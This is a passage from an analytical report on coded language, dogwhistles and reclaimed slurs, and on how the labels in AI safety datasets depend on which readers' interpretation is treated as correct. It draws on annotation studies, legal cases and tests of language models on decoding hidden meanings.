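# Whose Reading Counts: Coded Language and Ground Truth in AI Safety Data

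## Coded language and how a safety dataset gets its labels

Coded language is any word, number, emoji or symbol whose full meaning is clear only to readers with particular knowledge. It complicates the building of safety datasets, the collections of labelled text used to train AI models to recognise harmful content, because two careful readers can interpret the same sentence differently. For example, in the sentence "we need to end the cosmopolitan experiment", many people read "cosmopolitan" as "worldly", while some read it as "Jewish".

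The sentence paraphrases a line from *Senator Josh Hawley's Speech at the National Conservatism Conference* (2019). In the speech, given that July, Hawley, a Missouri Republican, set the "great American middle" against an upper class loyal mainly to "the global community". Critics heard an echo of "rootless cosmopolitan", an antisemitic smear that Stalin popularised. According to The Times of Israel's *Senator's speech an anti-Semitic dog whistle or poli-sci speak?* (2019), Hawley rejected the charge and said he was using "cosmopolitan" as the philosopher Martha Nussbaum does, to mean a person whose first allegiance is to humanity as a whole. Anyone who has to label the sentence either harmful or harmless must side with one set of readers.

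### How a dogwhistle works

A dogwhistle is an expression that sounds ordinary to most people but carries a second, often hateful, meaning for a few. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023), which also includes a glossary of such expressions, explains the mechanism with an account by Henderson and McCready. The speaker conveys both the content of the message and a persona, meaning the social identity that the choice of words suggests. The few who know the code pick up both and use them together to work out that, for example, a speaker talking about "cosmopolitans" means Jews. Everybody else picks up only the content and takes it literally, so the speaker can answer any complaint by saying that nothing else was intended.

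Henderson and McCready separate dogwhistles that only signal a persona from dogwhistles that also change what the message implies. "Cosmopolitan" changes the message, because it stands in for the name of a group. When a symbol or an in-joke only signals that its author belongs to a movement, the text has no hidden statement for a rater to find.

A labeler can't identify a dogwhistle from the word alone, since most uses of "cosmopolitan" are innocent. Dogwhistles also work only while outsiders fail to notice them, so their users keep switching to new ones. Mendelsohn and colleagues give the example of Willie Horton, a Black prisoner whose name and face appeared in a 1988 campaign advertisement for George Bush. Once critics had publicly called the advertisement racist, the name stopped working as a dogwhistle.

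The account explains how a dogwhistle succeeds but doesn't establish whether a particular speaker sent one. In Hawley's case, the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, was careful not to judge what he meant. It found "nothing outwardly anti-Semitic" in the speech but said that some of the phrases "may resonate with extremists", which is a claim about what an audience might hear.

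### Harm that only outsiders see

Harmless language can also be mistaken for abuse. One example is a reclaimed slur, which members of the group it was used against now use among themselves for solidarity or pride. To someone outside the group, it can look like plain abuse. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) notes that many trans and non-binary communities also use mock rudeness to build solidarity. Dialect alone can be enough to make a comment seem toxic. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) recounts earlier findings about Perspective API, a public tool that scores text for toxicity. The tool tended to give higher scores to comments in African American English than to other comments, and it was more likely to score harmless tweets by drag queens as toxic than tweets by known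 white supremacists.

Outsiders don't know a dogwhistle's second meaning, but what a reader of a reclaimed slur is missing is often the speaker's identity. To account for this in their labels, Dorn and colleagues turned tweets by non-binary users into 109 templates and filled the gaps with various slurs. Gender-queer raters judged each result twice, once supposing that the author belonged to the group the slur names and once supposing the opposite, so the same text could get two correct labels.

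*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) collected six ratings for each of 6,822 posts about eight groups, half from members of the group concerned and half from other people. The two sets of raters disagreed on 27.5 percent of posts. The paper calls a disagreement "missed harm" when only the targeted group's raters see harm, and "amplified harm" when only the outside raters do. Amplified harm was more common overall, especially for posts about women, LGBTQ+ people, Jews and Black people, but missed harm was more common for posts about Asians. The posts were machine-written, so these rates may not carry over to real platforms. Both terms also assume that the targeted group's reading is the right one, which is an ethical position that needs an argument.

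Research on coded language uses "in-group" in two conflicting senses. Mendelsohn and colleagues use "in-group" for the people who share a code's hidden meaning, so the in-group for "cosmopolitan" consists of antisemites. Suvarna and colleagues use "ingroup" for the people a post is about, so the ingroup for a post using that word would be Jews. To avoid confusion, this report calls the people who share a dogwhistle's hidden meaning the *code's audience*, and the people whom the message is about or may harm the *target group*. A *target-group rater* belongs to the target group and an *outside rater* does not. Neither rater term implies knowledge of a code, since a target-group rater may never have seen one that an outside rater has studied for years.

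### Not knowing and judging differently

Two raters can disagree because one of them does not know what an expression means, or because both know and judge it differently. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, in effect suggest distinguishing these cases by giving raters more information, such as the missing context, subject expertise or more time. This should reduce disagreement that comes from ignorance, but not disagreement between equally informed raters.

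The row over Hawley's speech contained both kinds. Many listeners presumably didn't know that "cosmopolitan" had been used as a word for Jews, and a sentence of explanation would have changed how they understood the speech. But the people arguing in public were well informed, and a glossary entry would probably not have brought Paul Krugman and Yoram Hazony any closer to agreement. Krugman, a columnist, told Jewish readers who weren't scared by the word to read some history. Hazony, the American-Israeli professor who organised the conference, answered that it was a normal academic term with no anti-Jewish overtone. Nussbaum declined to discuss the speech itself but said that people had often used the label to imply that Jews were disloyal.

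Reclaimed slurs give a cleaner case, because researchers have asked only people from the communities concerned. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) had Black raters label tweets containing the n-word, LGBTQIA+ raters label tweets containing the f-word, and women label tweets containing the b-word. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. It works with any number of raters, with missing answers, and with ordered scales, where it can count small disagreements less than large ones. Alpha was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word.

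These raters needed little explanation of what the words meant. They may have made different guesses about who wrote each tweet, but the study largely accounts for this by having them say whether they would report the tweet if its author belonged to the community and whether they would if the author did not. Agreement was low under both assumptions, at 0.18 and 0.15. The study is small, with 21 completed annotation tasks from volunteers recruited through networks such as Black in AI and Queer in AI, and the tweets still lacked other context. Even so, most of the remaining disagreement looks like a difference of judgement.

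Larger datasets give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In HateXplain, a collection of posts that raters sorted as hateful, offensive or neither, *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found disagreement on 48.7 percent of 15,383 training posts. In 42.6 percent of 950 disputed test posts, raters disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or merely offensive. These raters all noticed something wrong and differed over how bad it was, though one of them could have marked a swear word as offensive and missed the code that made the post hateful. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, report that Sandri and colleagues sorted disagreements about offensive language into sloppy work, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity, and found subjectivity the most common. That result covers offensive posts in general, and missing information probably matters more when posts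 are coded.

A single odd label may be a slip, since some disagreement reflects neither ignorance nor judgement. Xu and Jurgens also cite work by Abercrombie and colleagues in which raters gave inconsistent answers about a quarter of the time across four tasks.

Raters don't always use what they know. For *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) wrote 30 posts that an unfamiliar reader would pass as ordinary opinion but that someone with experience of the targeted group might understand differently. Of their 104 raters, 60 first had a short conversation with a chatbot about their own experience of the topic, without being told what any post meant. They rated the posts as more harmful than the other raters did (3.12 against 2.78 on a five-point scale) and agreed with one another less (an alpha of 0.066 against 0.111). Munir and colleagues acknowledge that raters may have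 guessed that the researchers wanted higher scores, but argue that this would have increased agreement. If they are right, a rater can have the relevant knowledge but not use it until prompted, and prompting can make raters disagree more.

Raters may disagree because some don't know a code, or because they all understand it but judge it differently, and these disagreements need different remedies. In the first case, the raters who know the code are right about its meaning, even if they are a small minority. The others can learn it or be replaced by raters who already know it. In the second case, no explanation will settle the disagreement, so someone has to choose whose judgement counts or keep more than one answer.

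### From a post to a label

A label results from a series of choices, and ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) document theirs unusually fully in *Latent Hatred*. To find examples of coded and indirect hate speech, they began with the Twitter accounts of American hate groups, three for each of eight ideologies, and collected about 4.7 million tweets. They kept tweets containing words typical of each ideology and removed those that a classifier or a list of known slurs and swear words marked as openly abusive. More often, dataset builders search for suspect words. In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) found that 73 of the 135 hate speech datasets they examined selected items by keyword or hashtag. A keyword search finds only codes already on its list, so raters see newer ones only by chance.

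ElSherief and colleagues hired raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers had to score at least 90 percent on a five-question test, which meant answering all five correctly. The test checked whether they understood the task, not whether they knew the codes. Wang and colleagues found no information about who the raters were for 78 of the datasets they examined, more than half, so nobody can check whose reading those labels record.

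Labels depend on the instructions as much as on the raters. Under prescriptive instructions, all raters apply the same definition, while under descriptive instructions each rater gives a personal view. ElSherief and colleagues gave raters Twitter's definition of hate speech, with examples of explicit hate, implicit hate and harmless posts. The exact question also matters. Suvarna and colleagues asked whether a post would be toxic *to the target group*, so raters outside the group had to predict someone else's reaction, while raters in the group could consult their own.

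Three workers labelled each tweet in *Latent Hatred*. All three agreed on 45.6 percent of tweets, and at least two agreed on 95.3 percent. Raw percentages overstate how consistent raters are, because people who answer at random also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this when there are two raters. It takes the share of items on which they agree, subtracts the share expected by chance given how often each rater uses each label, and divides by the largest value that difference could have. Two raters who agree on 80 percent of items, where chance would give 50 percent, get a kappa of 0.6. ElSherief and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, a related measure for larger groups, when they sorted the implicit hate into finer types. Crowd workers had reached less than 30 percent agreement on that task, so three trained research assistants took over and reached a kappa of 0.61, and later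 0.55.

Agreement statistics are a poor guide to whether raters have understood a code. Munir and colleagues point out that a set of posts chosen because their meaning depends on the reader's experience cannot produce a high alpha, however good the raters are. Raters can also agree because they have all missed the code, which is harder to spot. If one rater in ten recognises a dogwhistle, three raters drawn at random will all miss it, and so agree perfectly, about 73 percent of the time.

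The next step is aggregation, the rule that turns several answers into one label. Majority vote is the usual choice, and ElSherief and colleagues used it to label 4,909 tweets as implicit hate. Trained research assistants then reviewed those tweets and reversed about 15 percent of the crowd's labels, marking those tweets as not hateful and leaving 4,153. A single assistant made that decision for most of the tweets, because after the training rounds each assistant reviewed a separate share.

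Finally, developers train a model on the labeled data. This may be a simple classifier that sorts posts into harmful and harmless. It may also be a reward model, which learns from human comparisons to score a language model's responses and guide that model's training, or a guard model, a language model trained to judge whether text breaks a safety policy. For their own classifiers, Suvarna and colleagues took the target-group raters' scores on a scale of one to five and counted anything above three as toxic. The classifiers then learn only from ones and zeros, which don't show whether raters disagreed about a post.

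## Five candidates for the reader whose interpretation sets the standard

The obvious candidates to set the correct label for "we need to end the cosmopolitan experiment" are the speaker, the code's audience, the target group, the ordinary reader and the trained expert. A reclaimed slur is a second test case. Suppose a gay man greets a friend with the f-slur in a public post. He means it warmly, his friend laughs, and a stranger reports the post as abuse.

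### Is the hidden meaning in the words?

If "Jewish" were one of the meanings of "cosmopolitan", we could settle the matter with a good enough dictionary and wouldn't need to choose a reader. *Code words in political discourse* (Khoo, 2017) looks for a hidden meaning of this kind in "inner city", a phrase that makes many Americans think of poor Black neighbourhoods. The first possibility is that the phrase is ambiguous. "Funny" can mean "humorous" or "strange", so "Smith is a funny man who is not humorous" makes sense. If "inner city" could also mean "poor and Black", it would make sense to call a pastor who lives and works in the suburbs an "inner city pastor", but that sounds like a contradiction.

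The philosopher Jason Stanley makes a subtler proposal, that some words carry a background message alongside the main one. For example, "John stopped smoking" also conveys that John used to smoke. Stanley thinks that "welfare" carries a background message about Black people in the same way. Khoo answers that speakers can't deny a message of this sort without contradicting themselves. "John stopped smoking, and he never smoked" is contradictory, whereas "inner city families, most of whom are white" may be false but is coherent, as is "a cosmopolitan who isn't Jewish."

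Khoo concludes that code words are not code for anything. A listener who already believes that inner cities are mostly poor and Black hears that a programme helps inner-city families, and infers that it helps poor Black families. The inference relies on the listener's own belief, so the listener can draw it even if the speaker knows nothing about that belief.

McCready (2020), in *Dogwhistles, Trust and Ideology*, objects that any other phrase for the same places should then have the same effect, and "downtown neighborhoods" doesn't. Khoo had partly anticipated this. People can believe something about a place under one description and not under another, and they can hold beliefs about the word itself, such as who tends to use it. Beliefs about who uses a word are also the basis of the persona account that the linguists Henderson and McCready, in *Signaling without Saying* (2024), develop.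 McCready expresses the listener's reasoning as a formula:

P(persona | message) ∝ P(persona) × P(message | persona)

The probability that a speaker has a certain persona, given the words used, is proportional to how common that persona is multiplied by how likely such a person is to use those words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener thinks 5 percent of politicians are antisemites, that an antisemite would say "cosmopolitan" in one speech out of five, and that anyone else would say it in one out of a hundred. Hearing the word should raise this listener's probability of antisemitism from 5 to about 51 percent. A listener who thinks both kinds of politician use the word equally often should stay at 5 percent. McCready then adds up the speaker's utility over the whole audience, counting how much each listener likes or dislikes the persona they detect. A dogwhistle benefits the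 speaker when sympathetic listeners notice it and hostile ones don't.

Neither account fits "88" very well. Neo-Nazis use the number for "Heil Hitler" because H is the eighth letter, as Oxford University Press' *Dogwhistles* (2024) explains. No stereotype about the number would lead a listener to that meaning, so people have to learn the code. Quaranto's *Dog Whistles, Covertly Coded Speech, and the Practices that Enable Them* attributes the hidden meaning to a community's habits. On this account, coded speech needs two practices that use the same expression in the same settings, one familiar to every competent speaker and the other only to some. The second practice can be harmless. Some American hospitals page "Dr. Strong" to call security staff to a combative patient, and most visitors hear only a doctor's name.

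Inference from a stereotype best explains the hidden meaning of "inner city", and a learned convention explains that of "88". Both help explain "cosmopolitan", because it has a history as a label for Jews and the stereotype of Jews as rootless keeps that label intelligible. Under either explanation, the hidden meaning depends on what listeners know and believe, so someone still has to choose which reader's interpretation sets the standard.

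Slurs work differently because their hostile meaning is public. McCready points out that nobody can know what "kraut" means without knowing that it is derogatory, whereas plenty of people know what "welfare" means without knowing its racial associations. When a group reclaims a slur, the friendly meaning belongs to a smaller group of speakers.

### The speaker's intention

Calling a sentence hateful usually means accusing someone, and it seems unfair to accuse people of things they didn't mean. For the same reason, we don't call a sincere mistake a lie. By this standard, the "cosmopolitan" sentence is harmless if Hawley meant what Nussbaum means by the word, and antisemitic if he was hinting at Jews. The standard also handles the greeting well, because it counts the gay man's post as friendly and the same word from a hostile stranger as abuse.

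But a dogwhistle can affect an audience without anyone intending it to. In *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language* (2018), the philosopher Jennifer Saul gives the example of the reporters who covered the Willie Horton advertisement. The original ran only briefly in a small area. News programmes then showed it repeatedly in items about crime or negative campaigning, spreading its racial effect across the country. Saul calls these repeats "amplifier dogwhistles" and sees no reason to think that most of the journalists meant anything racial.

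Intentions are also hard to discover. In 2012 Jeremy Corbyn, later the leader of Britain's Labour Party, posted support online for an artist whose mural showed hook-nosed bankers. Saul, writing for Oxford University Press, recalls thinking at first that Corbyn must have recognised the antisemitic imagery. But many British friends did not see it and were sceptical when Saul pointed it out, which left Saul unsure whether Corbyn had recognised it.

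A defender of intention can reply that blame and harm are separate matters. Saul makes a similar point, that people who unwittingly repeat a dogwhistle aren't responsible for the original but are still answerable for the effects of what they say. That seems right, and it makes intention more relevant to punishing a user than to labelling a text. Raters also can't see intentions. If the instructions tell them to label by intention, the dataset will contain their guesses, and someone will still have to decide whose guesses to trust.

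### The code's audience

Antisemites are the people who know what other antisemites mean by "cosmopolitan". If the worry is that the sentence will encourage them, their interpretation matters more than anyone else's. By this standard, the sentence is harmful whenever antisemites take it to be about Jews, and the greeting is harmless because the people who share the friendly meaning of the f-word are mostly members of the group the slur targets.

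Defamation law applies the same idea in its doctrine of innuendo, which covers meanings that only readers with special knowledge would find in a statement. In the English case *Cassidy v Daily Mirror Newspapers* (1929), a newspaper printed a photograph of a man and a woman with news of their engagement. The man's wife sued because people who knew her would conclude that she had been living with him unmarried. The Court of Appeal upheld her award, even though the newspaper hadn't known that he was married.

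But a code's audience makes a poor judge, because it can give innocent words a coded meaning. Followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory adopted "Save the Children", the name of a long-established charity, as a slogan. If their reading set the standard, the charity's use of its own name would count as coded language. Some dogwhistles also have no knowing audience. Saul distinguishes overt codes such as "88", which the intended audience consciously understands, from covert dogwhistles, which influence people who don't notice them. In an experiment by Hurwitz and Peffley that Saul describes, some respondents answered a question about building prisons for "violent criminals" and others a question about "violent inner city criminals". Racial attitudes predicted the answers only when the question included "inner city". Saul argues that a covert dogwhistle fails once the audience recognises what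 the speaker is trying to do. Asking those respondents what the phrase meant to them would therefore reveal little.

Quaranto's account suggests a partial answer. To receive a coded message, a person only needs to be familiar with the narrower practice and doesn't have to approve of it. A researcher who has spent years reading extremist forums can report how antisemites use "cosmopolitan", so a dataset builder doesn't need to recruit antisemites. Context can also help settle how a contaminated word is being used. Quaranto imagines constitutional scholars discussing whether "states' rights" allow a state to set its own rules on face masks, where the phrase's old racist use might not be available. The code's audience then provides evidence about what a phrase means, and someone else decides whether that meaning is harmful.

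### The target group

People usually defend the target group's reading with a standpoint argument: those who regularly face a kind of hostility are better placed to recognise it, because they have seen its signs more often and suffer more when they miss one. The Executive Council of Australian Jewry argues in *18C 10 Key Points to Guide the Perplexed* (2017) that the law's generic "reasonable person" lacks the background knowledge to judge what is likely to offend or intimidate a particular minority. Saul, who is half-Jewish, noticed imagery in the mural that many friends missed.

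That is a claim about knowledge. People easily confuse it with a claim about authority, which is that those who bear a harm have a right to decide what counts as one. A historian of Soviet antisemitism who isn't Jewish may know more about "cosmopolitan" as an insult than most Jews do, but it isn't aimed at her. A gay fifteen-year-old who has never heard the f-slur used affectionately has a large stake in how people use it but knows little about that use.

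The difference matters for building a dataset. If target-group raters are included for their knowledge, well-trained outsiders can replace them and good evidence can overrule them. Outsiders cannot replace them, however well trained, if they are included because the decision is theirs to make. ECAJ also makes a fairness argument that depends on neither claim. Under a general community standard, a minority's unpopularity might count against its complaint, even though unpopular minorities are the ones who need the protection.

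Australian law gives the target group a central place. Section 18C of the Racial Discrimination Act, which Joseph (2011) quotes, covers public acts that are reasonably likely "to offend, insult, humiliate or intimidate" a person or group. Such an act is unlawful if the person did it because of the race, colour or national or ethnic origin of someone in that group, unless an exemption applies. The Federal Court of Australia's *Hanson v Faruqi* (2026) applies this test to a tweet. After Queen Elizabeth II died, Senator Mehreen Faruqi tweeted that she could not mourn the leader of a "racist empire". Senator Pauline Hanson replied by telling her to "piss off back to Pakistan". The trial judge considered how a reasonable person in Faruqi's position would react, and how "a reasonable hypothetical member of the identified groups" would. One of those groups was Muslims who are people of colour in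 Australia. In July 2026 three appeal judges upheld his finding that Hanson's tweet was unlawful.

The obvious objection is that members of a group can disagree, so even if the right belongs to the group, someone still has to decide which member should exercise it. Krugman and Hazony are both Jewish and disagreed completely about Hawley's speech, and the LGBTQIA+ raters in Chance and colleagues' study rarely agreed about the f-word.

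Australian courts apply the standard of a reasonable member of the group. The judge imagines a representative member with the outlook of someone in a free and tolerant society, so one person's unusual sensitivity doesn't decide the case. The judge also hears evidence. Faruqi called nine "autobiographical witnesses" as well as experts, and the appeal judges held that the trial judge had been right to admit and rely on such evidence. A dataset has no judge to do this. The average of three target-group raters' scores is not the same as the considered view of a reasonable member, though it may be the closest a dataset builder can afford.

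British police practice went further. In its 1999 report, the Stephen Lawrence Inquiry, which William Macpherson led after the murder of a Black teenager in London, defined a racist incident as any incident "perceived to be racist by the victim or any other person". The perception doesn't have to be reasonable, and the person who has it needn't belong to the target group. The definition suits its purpose, which was to ensure that police recorded and investigated complaints, because an investigation can still find that nothing racist happened. A training label is closer to a verdict, since the model is trained to treat it as true. A dataset that copied Macpherson's rule would label the "cosmopolitan" sentence or the greeting harmful if even one person objected to it.

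### The ordinary reader

The ordinary reader's great advantage is predictability, because speakers can foresee what most people will understand by their words but not every association some group might have. The standard is also the same for everybody. A 2014 proposal to rewrite Australia's law, which Clark et al. (2014) quote, would have judged speech "by the standards of an ordinary reasonable member of the Australian community", but Parliament didn't adopt it.

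Judges already use an ordinary reader for part of the task. In *Eatock v Bolt* (2011), the Federal Court of Australia considered two newspaper articles in which the columnist Andrew Bolt mocked fair-skinned people who identified as Aboriginal. To decide what the articles conveyed, the judge imagined an ordinary reasonable reader who reads them once, without analysing them carefully, but does read between the lines. Bolt had written that he didn't accuse the people he named of opportunism. The judge thought readers would take this as a formality, given the rest of the article, whether or not Bolt intended it that way. The court separately considered how the people concerned were likely to react.

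Ordinary readers can see through a clumsy disclaimer, but a dogwhistle is harder to catch because its users choose it so that ordinary readers will miss it. In his 2003 State of the Union address, President George W. Bush used a phrase from a hymn when he spoke of the "wonder-working power" of the American people's goodness and faith. According to Mendoza-Denton (2023), the political scientist Bethany Albertson found that 89 percent of Pentecostals recognised the reference, compared with 9 percent of a more general sample. If most readers know as little about "cosmopolitan", the sentence will count as harmless almost by definition under an ordinary-reader standard. The greeting will probably count as harmful, since the slur's hostile meaning is the one that everyone knows.

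One way to keep the ordinary reader as the standard is to supply the facts that reader is missing. Innuendo cases work in roughly this way. The claimant proves the special facts, and the court asks what a reasonable reader who knew them would have understood. An informed ordinary reader would know the history of "cosmopolitan" and that the man greeting his friend is gay. But somebody has to decide which facts to supply, and that person is generally an expert.

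### The trained expert

Experts can learn many codes, including those aimed at groups they don't belong to, and can explain their reasons to people who disagree. An expert on extremist language would know that "cosmopolitan" has an antisemitic history and that Nussbaum's use of it is respectable. An expert on queer speech, who may well be a different person, would recognise the greeting.

Experts may find codes everywhere. George Soros's name is a common antisemitic dogwhistle, but he is also a real person whose political donations people have good reason to discuss. "Immigration" can be a dogwhistle for several different prejudices, but it is also a subject democracies have to discuss. Someone who has spent years studying the coded uses of such words may give too little weight to the plain uses, which are far more common. Expertise in meaning also doesn't give anyone special authority to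 decide how much offence is too much. An expert can tell raters what the f-word signals between friends, but can't settle whether a public platform should accept it.

The natural reply is that an expert's claims about a code can be checked, unlike a bare report of feeling offended, though some critics deny this.

### Can anyone refute an accusation of dogwhistling?

George Case, in Quillette's *Whistling in the Dark* (2023), complains that such accusations rest on "rigged logic", because politicians are criticized for extremism if they say something extreme and for disguising it if they say something moderate. Case adds that the charge lets people dismiss an argument on a topic such as immigration without answering it.

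Denials can't clear the speaker either. Fus Holmedal (2026) argues that plausible deniability makes dogwhistles powerful tools of manipulation because it helps the message spread and makes the message seem more acceptable. If every competent dogwhistler would deny the charge, just as an innocent speaker would, a denial is weak evidence of innocence.

So the evidence has to come from somewhere other than the speaker. Researchers can test whether the supposed audience recognises the phrase, as Albertson did, or whether the phrase changes what people think. Khoo describes an experiment by White in which people read a news story about food stamps helping "African American", "inner city", "poor" or simply "American" families, depending on the version. Among white readers, racial prejudice became a significantly stronger predictor of opposition to food stamps only in the "inner city" version.

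A more recent study, *White by Another Name*, tested whether complaints of "anti-Christian bias" can work as a racial dogwhistle in four preregistered experiments with 4,307 participants. White Christians thought a politician who raised the issue was more willing to fight for white people than a comparison politician was. They also found this politician less offensive than one who complained of anti-white bias. A null result in any of these studies would have counted against the accusation.

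Records of past use provide another test. Quaranto traces "law and order" from Donald Trump back to Richard Nixon's 1968 campaign, and from there to the defence of white supremacy after the American Civil War. *The utility of (political) dogwhistles* proposes judging a dogwhistle by its sensitivity and specificity, which are roughly the share of intended listeners who catch it and the share of other listeners who miss it. By Albertson's figures, "wonder-working power" has a sensitivity of about 89 percent and a specificity of about 91 percent. If neo-Nazis neither recognise nor use a phrase more often than other people do, it is probably not one of their codes.

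The evidence so far is about phrases, and Case could fairly answer that accusations are about people. McCready's formula shows how large the gap between the two can be. If only 1 percent of politicians are antisemites and the other invented numbers from earlier stay the same, a politician who says "cosmopolitan" has about a 17 percent chance of being an antisemite, even though antisemites use the word twenty times as often as others do. A labeller who marked every use as antisemitic would be wrong about five times out of six. The surrounding text can raise the odds a good deal, and critics of Hawley's speech pointed to more than one phrase. But it takes much less usage evidence to show that a code exists than to show that a particular speaker is using it.

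### Is harm a fact or a response?

Much of the disagreement between the five candidates is about whether "harmful" is more like "poisonous" or "funny". A mushroom is poisonous whatever anyone thinks of it, so people who disagree about one can't all be right. Whether a joke is funny depends on how its audience responds, so it can be funny in one community and not in another without anyone being mistaken.

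If harm is like poison, which acts whether or not anyone notices it, then each text has one correct label and the raters' job is to detect it. When raters disagree, some of them must be wrong, so a dataset builder should look for the most accurate raters, whoever they are. Covert dogwhistles fit this view, because a phrase like "inner city" can make racial prejudice influence a decision about prisons even if everyone who reads it would call it harmless.

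Reclaimed slurs fit the other view better. If one gay man enjoys being greeted with a slur and another winces at it, no obvious further fact would show which of them has understood the word correctly. On this view, "harmful" is incomplete until someone adds "to whom", so a single label for all readers leaves out part of the answer.

I think most safety labels mix the two, and the law suggests how to handle this. Offence is a response, but a court applying section 18C still reaches a single verdict, because the test is how a reasonable member of a specified group would react. Once the group and the standard are fixed, a judge can be right or wrong about that reaction. But choosing them is an ethical decision that no number of ratings can settle. If a dataset builder asks only "is this harmful?", each rater privately chooses a reader. If the builder instead asks "Would a reasonable Jewish reader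 who knew the history of this word take the sentence as hostile?", raters can answer well or badly, and anyone who thinks this is the wrong reader can see what to object to.

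## Recording coded meanings and telling raters about them

A rater can judge the "cosmopolitan" sentence as an informed reader would only after someone has recorded the word's history and told the rater about it. The sentence also has to be selected for labelling, and the usual ways of finding harmful posts tend to miss it because they select posts that already seem hostile.

### Why coded posts rarely reach a rater

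Hateful posts are a small share of what people write, so dataset builders who label a random sample pay raters to read mostly harmless posts. Many builders therefore search by keyword instead, which misses any coded term not on their list.

A German case shows how little a post can contain for such a list to match. According to VOX-Pol's *Hate in Small Portions* (2026), a local politician for the far-right AfD shared a video in February 2026 asking whether "an Austrian painter" had been right that elites drink the blood of children. A juice-box emoji accompanied the word "elite". The painter can be taken as Hitler, the emoji is a code for Jews, and the blood-drinking comes from an antisemitic conspiracy theory that QAnon followers have revived. None of the words is a slur, and the politician said she had not recognised any of the references.

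The same article reports a study of TikTok, where the parts of a coded message may be spread across the image, caption, sound and hashtags. The researchers collected 20,965 posts through 34 hashtags, chosen from earlier research and their own scouting, and labeled 2,446 of the posts by hand. About 3 percent were clearly antisemitic. Another 19 percent were ambiguous, meaning they allowed an antisemitic reading without stating it. A dataset built only from the clear cases would therefore have left out most of the relevant posts. The researchers stress that the sample can't show how common antisemitism is on TikTok, since a hashtag search finds only posts that people chose to tag.

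Toxicity scores can also miss coded language. Mendelsohn and colleagues took 237 hateful sentence templates and filled in the target with a group's ordinary name, a slur or a dogwhistle, producing 7,665 sentences. On average, Perspective API gave the dogwhistle versions lower scores, whether the terms were racist, antisemitic or transphobic. These sentences were hateful even apart from the dogwhistle, whereas Hawley's line has no abuse around the code, so it would presumably score lower still. Perspective was also trained on earlier raters' labels, so a code those raters missed is likely to be left out of any new dataset filtered by its scores.

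Filtering by known words looks better than it is because it raises agreement among annotators. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) reports that annotators agree more when a tweet contains a known hate word. Adding coded posts to a dataset full of such words will therefore lower its agreement statistics.

That paper replaces the fixed word list with two methods from search engine testing. In pooling, people judge the posts that several different systems rank highest. In active learning, a model picks the posts whose labels would improve it most. Both methods capture a wider range of posts than the word list, though a post whose code none of the systems recognises will still rank low.

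Random sampling avoids the problem entirely, but it finds few examples of rare codes. For *HateDay* (2024), three annotators in each of twelve languages or countries labelled a random sample of 20,000 tweets. At a hypothetical rate of one tweet in 10,000, a sample of that size would contain about two examples of a particular code. The sample would still avoid a biased estimate of how common hate speech is, but two examples are too few to teach a model the code.

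### How researchers establish a hidden meaning

People who use a code have little reason to explain it to researchers, because it stops working once outsiders understand it. Mendelsohn and colleagues describe themselves as outsiders to nearly every community whose dogwhistles they recorded. Such researchers mostly collect codes that others have exposed, or search a community's posts for unusual vocabulary and ask a specialist to interpret it. Tests on real audiences, like Albertson's of "wonder-working power", are better evidence but cover only a few phrases.

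The glossary of Mendelsohn and colleagues collects 340 English-language dogwhistles that had already been exposed, mostly American, with more than a thousand spellings and variants. It draws on scholarship, news coverage, blogs and volunteer-written wikis, especially three pages of RationalWiki. Each entry gives the dogwhistle's hidden meaning, the persona it signals, an explanation from a linked source and at least one real example with its speaker and date.

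Whoever wrote the source therefore certifies the meaning, and the sources vary a lot. The explanation of "sex-based rights" comes from a post on Medium, a site where anyone can publish. Some entries are also easy to dispute. The online version, the Allen Institute for AI's *Glossary of Dogwhistles*, gives "Black men are irresponsible" as the hidden meaning of "absent fathers". Its example is a 2015 interview in which Senator Rand Paul mentioned "the lack of fathers" and then added, "This isn't just a racial thing". A rater who has only the entry can't tell whether to take that remark at face value, as a defender might, or as a cover story, as a critic might.

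The record is also ageing. Mendelsohn and colleagues intended it to be a "living glossary" and invited the public to send in new terms, but the online version still has 340 entries, the same number as in 2023. The most recent examples in its opening entries are from August 2022.

Mendelsohn and colleagues also tested whether GPT-3, a language model that newer ones have long since surpassed, could identify the codes' hidden meanings. They asked it about 480 terms and variants in twelve ways each, and one author checked all 5,760 answers. When they simply asked what a term meant, GPT-3 gave the hidden meaning 8.5 percent of the time. When they defined "dogwhistle" in the prompt and asked what the term "secretly" meant, the figure rose to 54.3 percent. GPT-3 did better on politicians' vocabulary than on internet slang, and worst on transphobic codes. When asked to list dogwhistles, it produced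 153 of the 340.

The scores are out of date, but the effect of the wording still matters. Every term in the test of meanings came from the glossary, so the test couldn't measure how often the word "secretly" would have led GPT-3 to invent a hidden meaning for an innocent word. Giving raters a list of codes could likewise lead them to see hidden meanings in innocent words.

### Separating coded uses from ordinary ones

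A glossary lists what a word can mean, but a rater still has to decide whether it has that meaning in a particular post. Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, used a language model to make that decision. They searched 45 controversial Reddit forums and US congressional speeches going back to 1900 for the glossary's terms. They found about 7.1 million matches and sampled 100,000 of them.

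Kruk and colleagues then used GPT-4 to sort the sample. In each prompt, they gave it a definition of dogwhistles, one term with its coded meaning, and ten sentences using the term, and asked which sentences used it as a dogwhistle. They ran every prompt three times and kept a sentence only if GPT-4 classified it as coded each time. This produced 16,550 examples of 298 dogwhistles, the most recent from September 2023.

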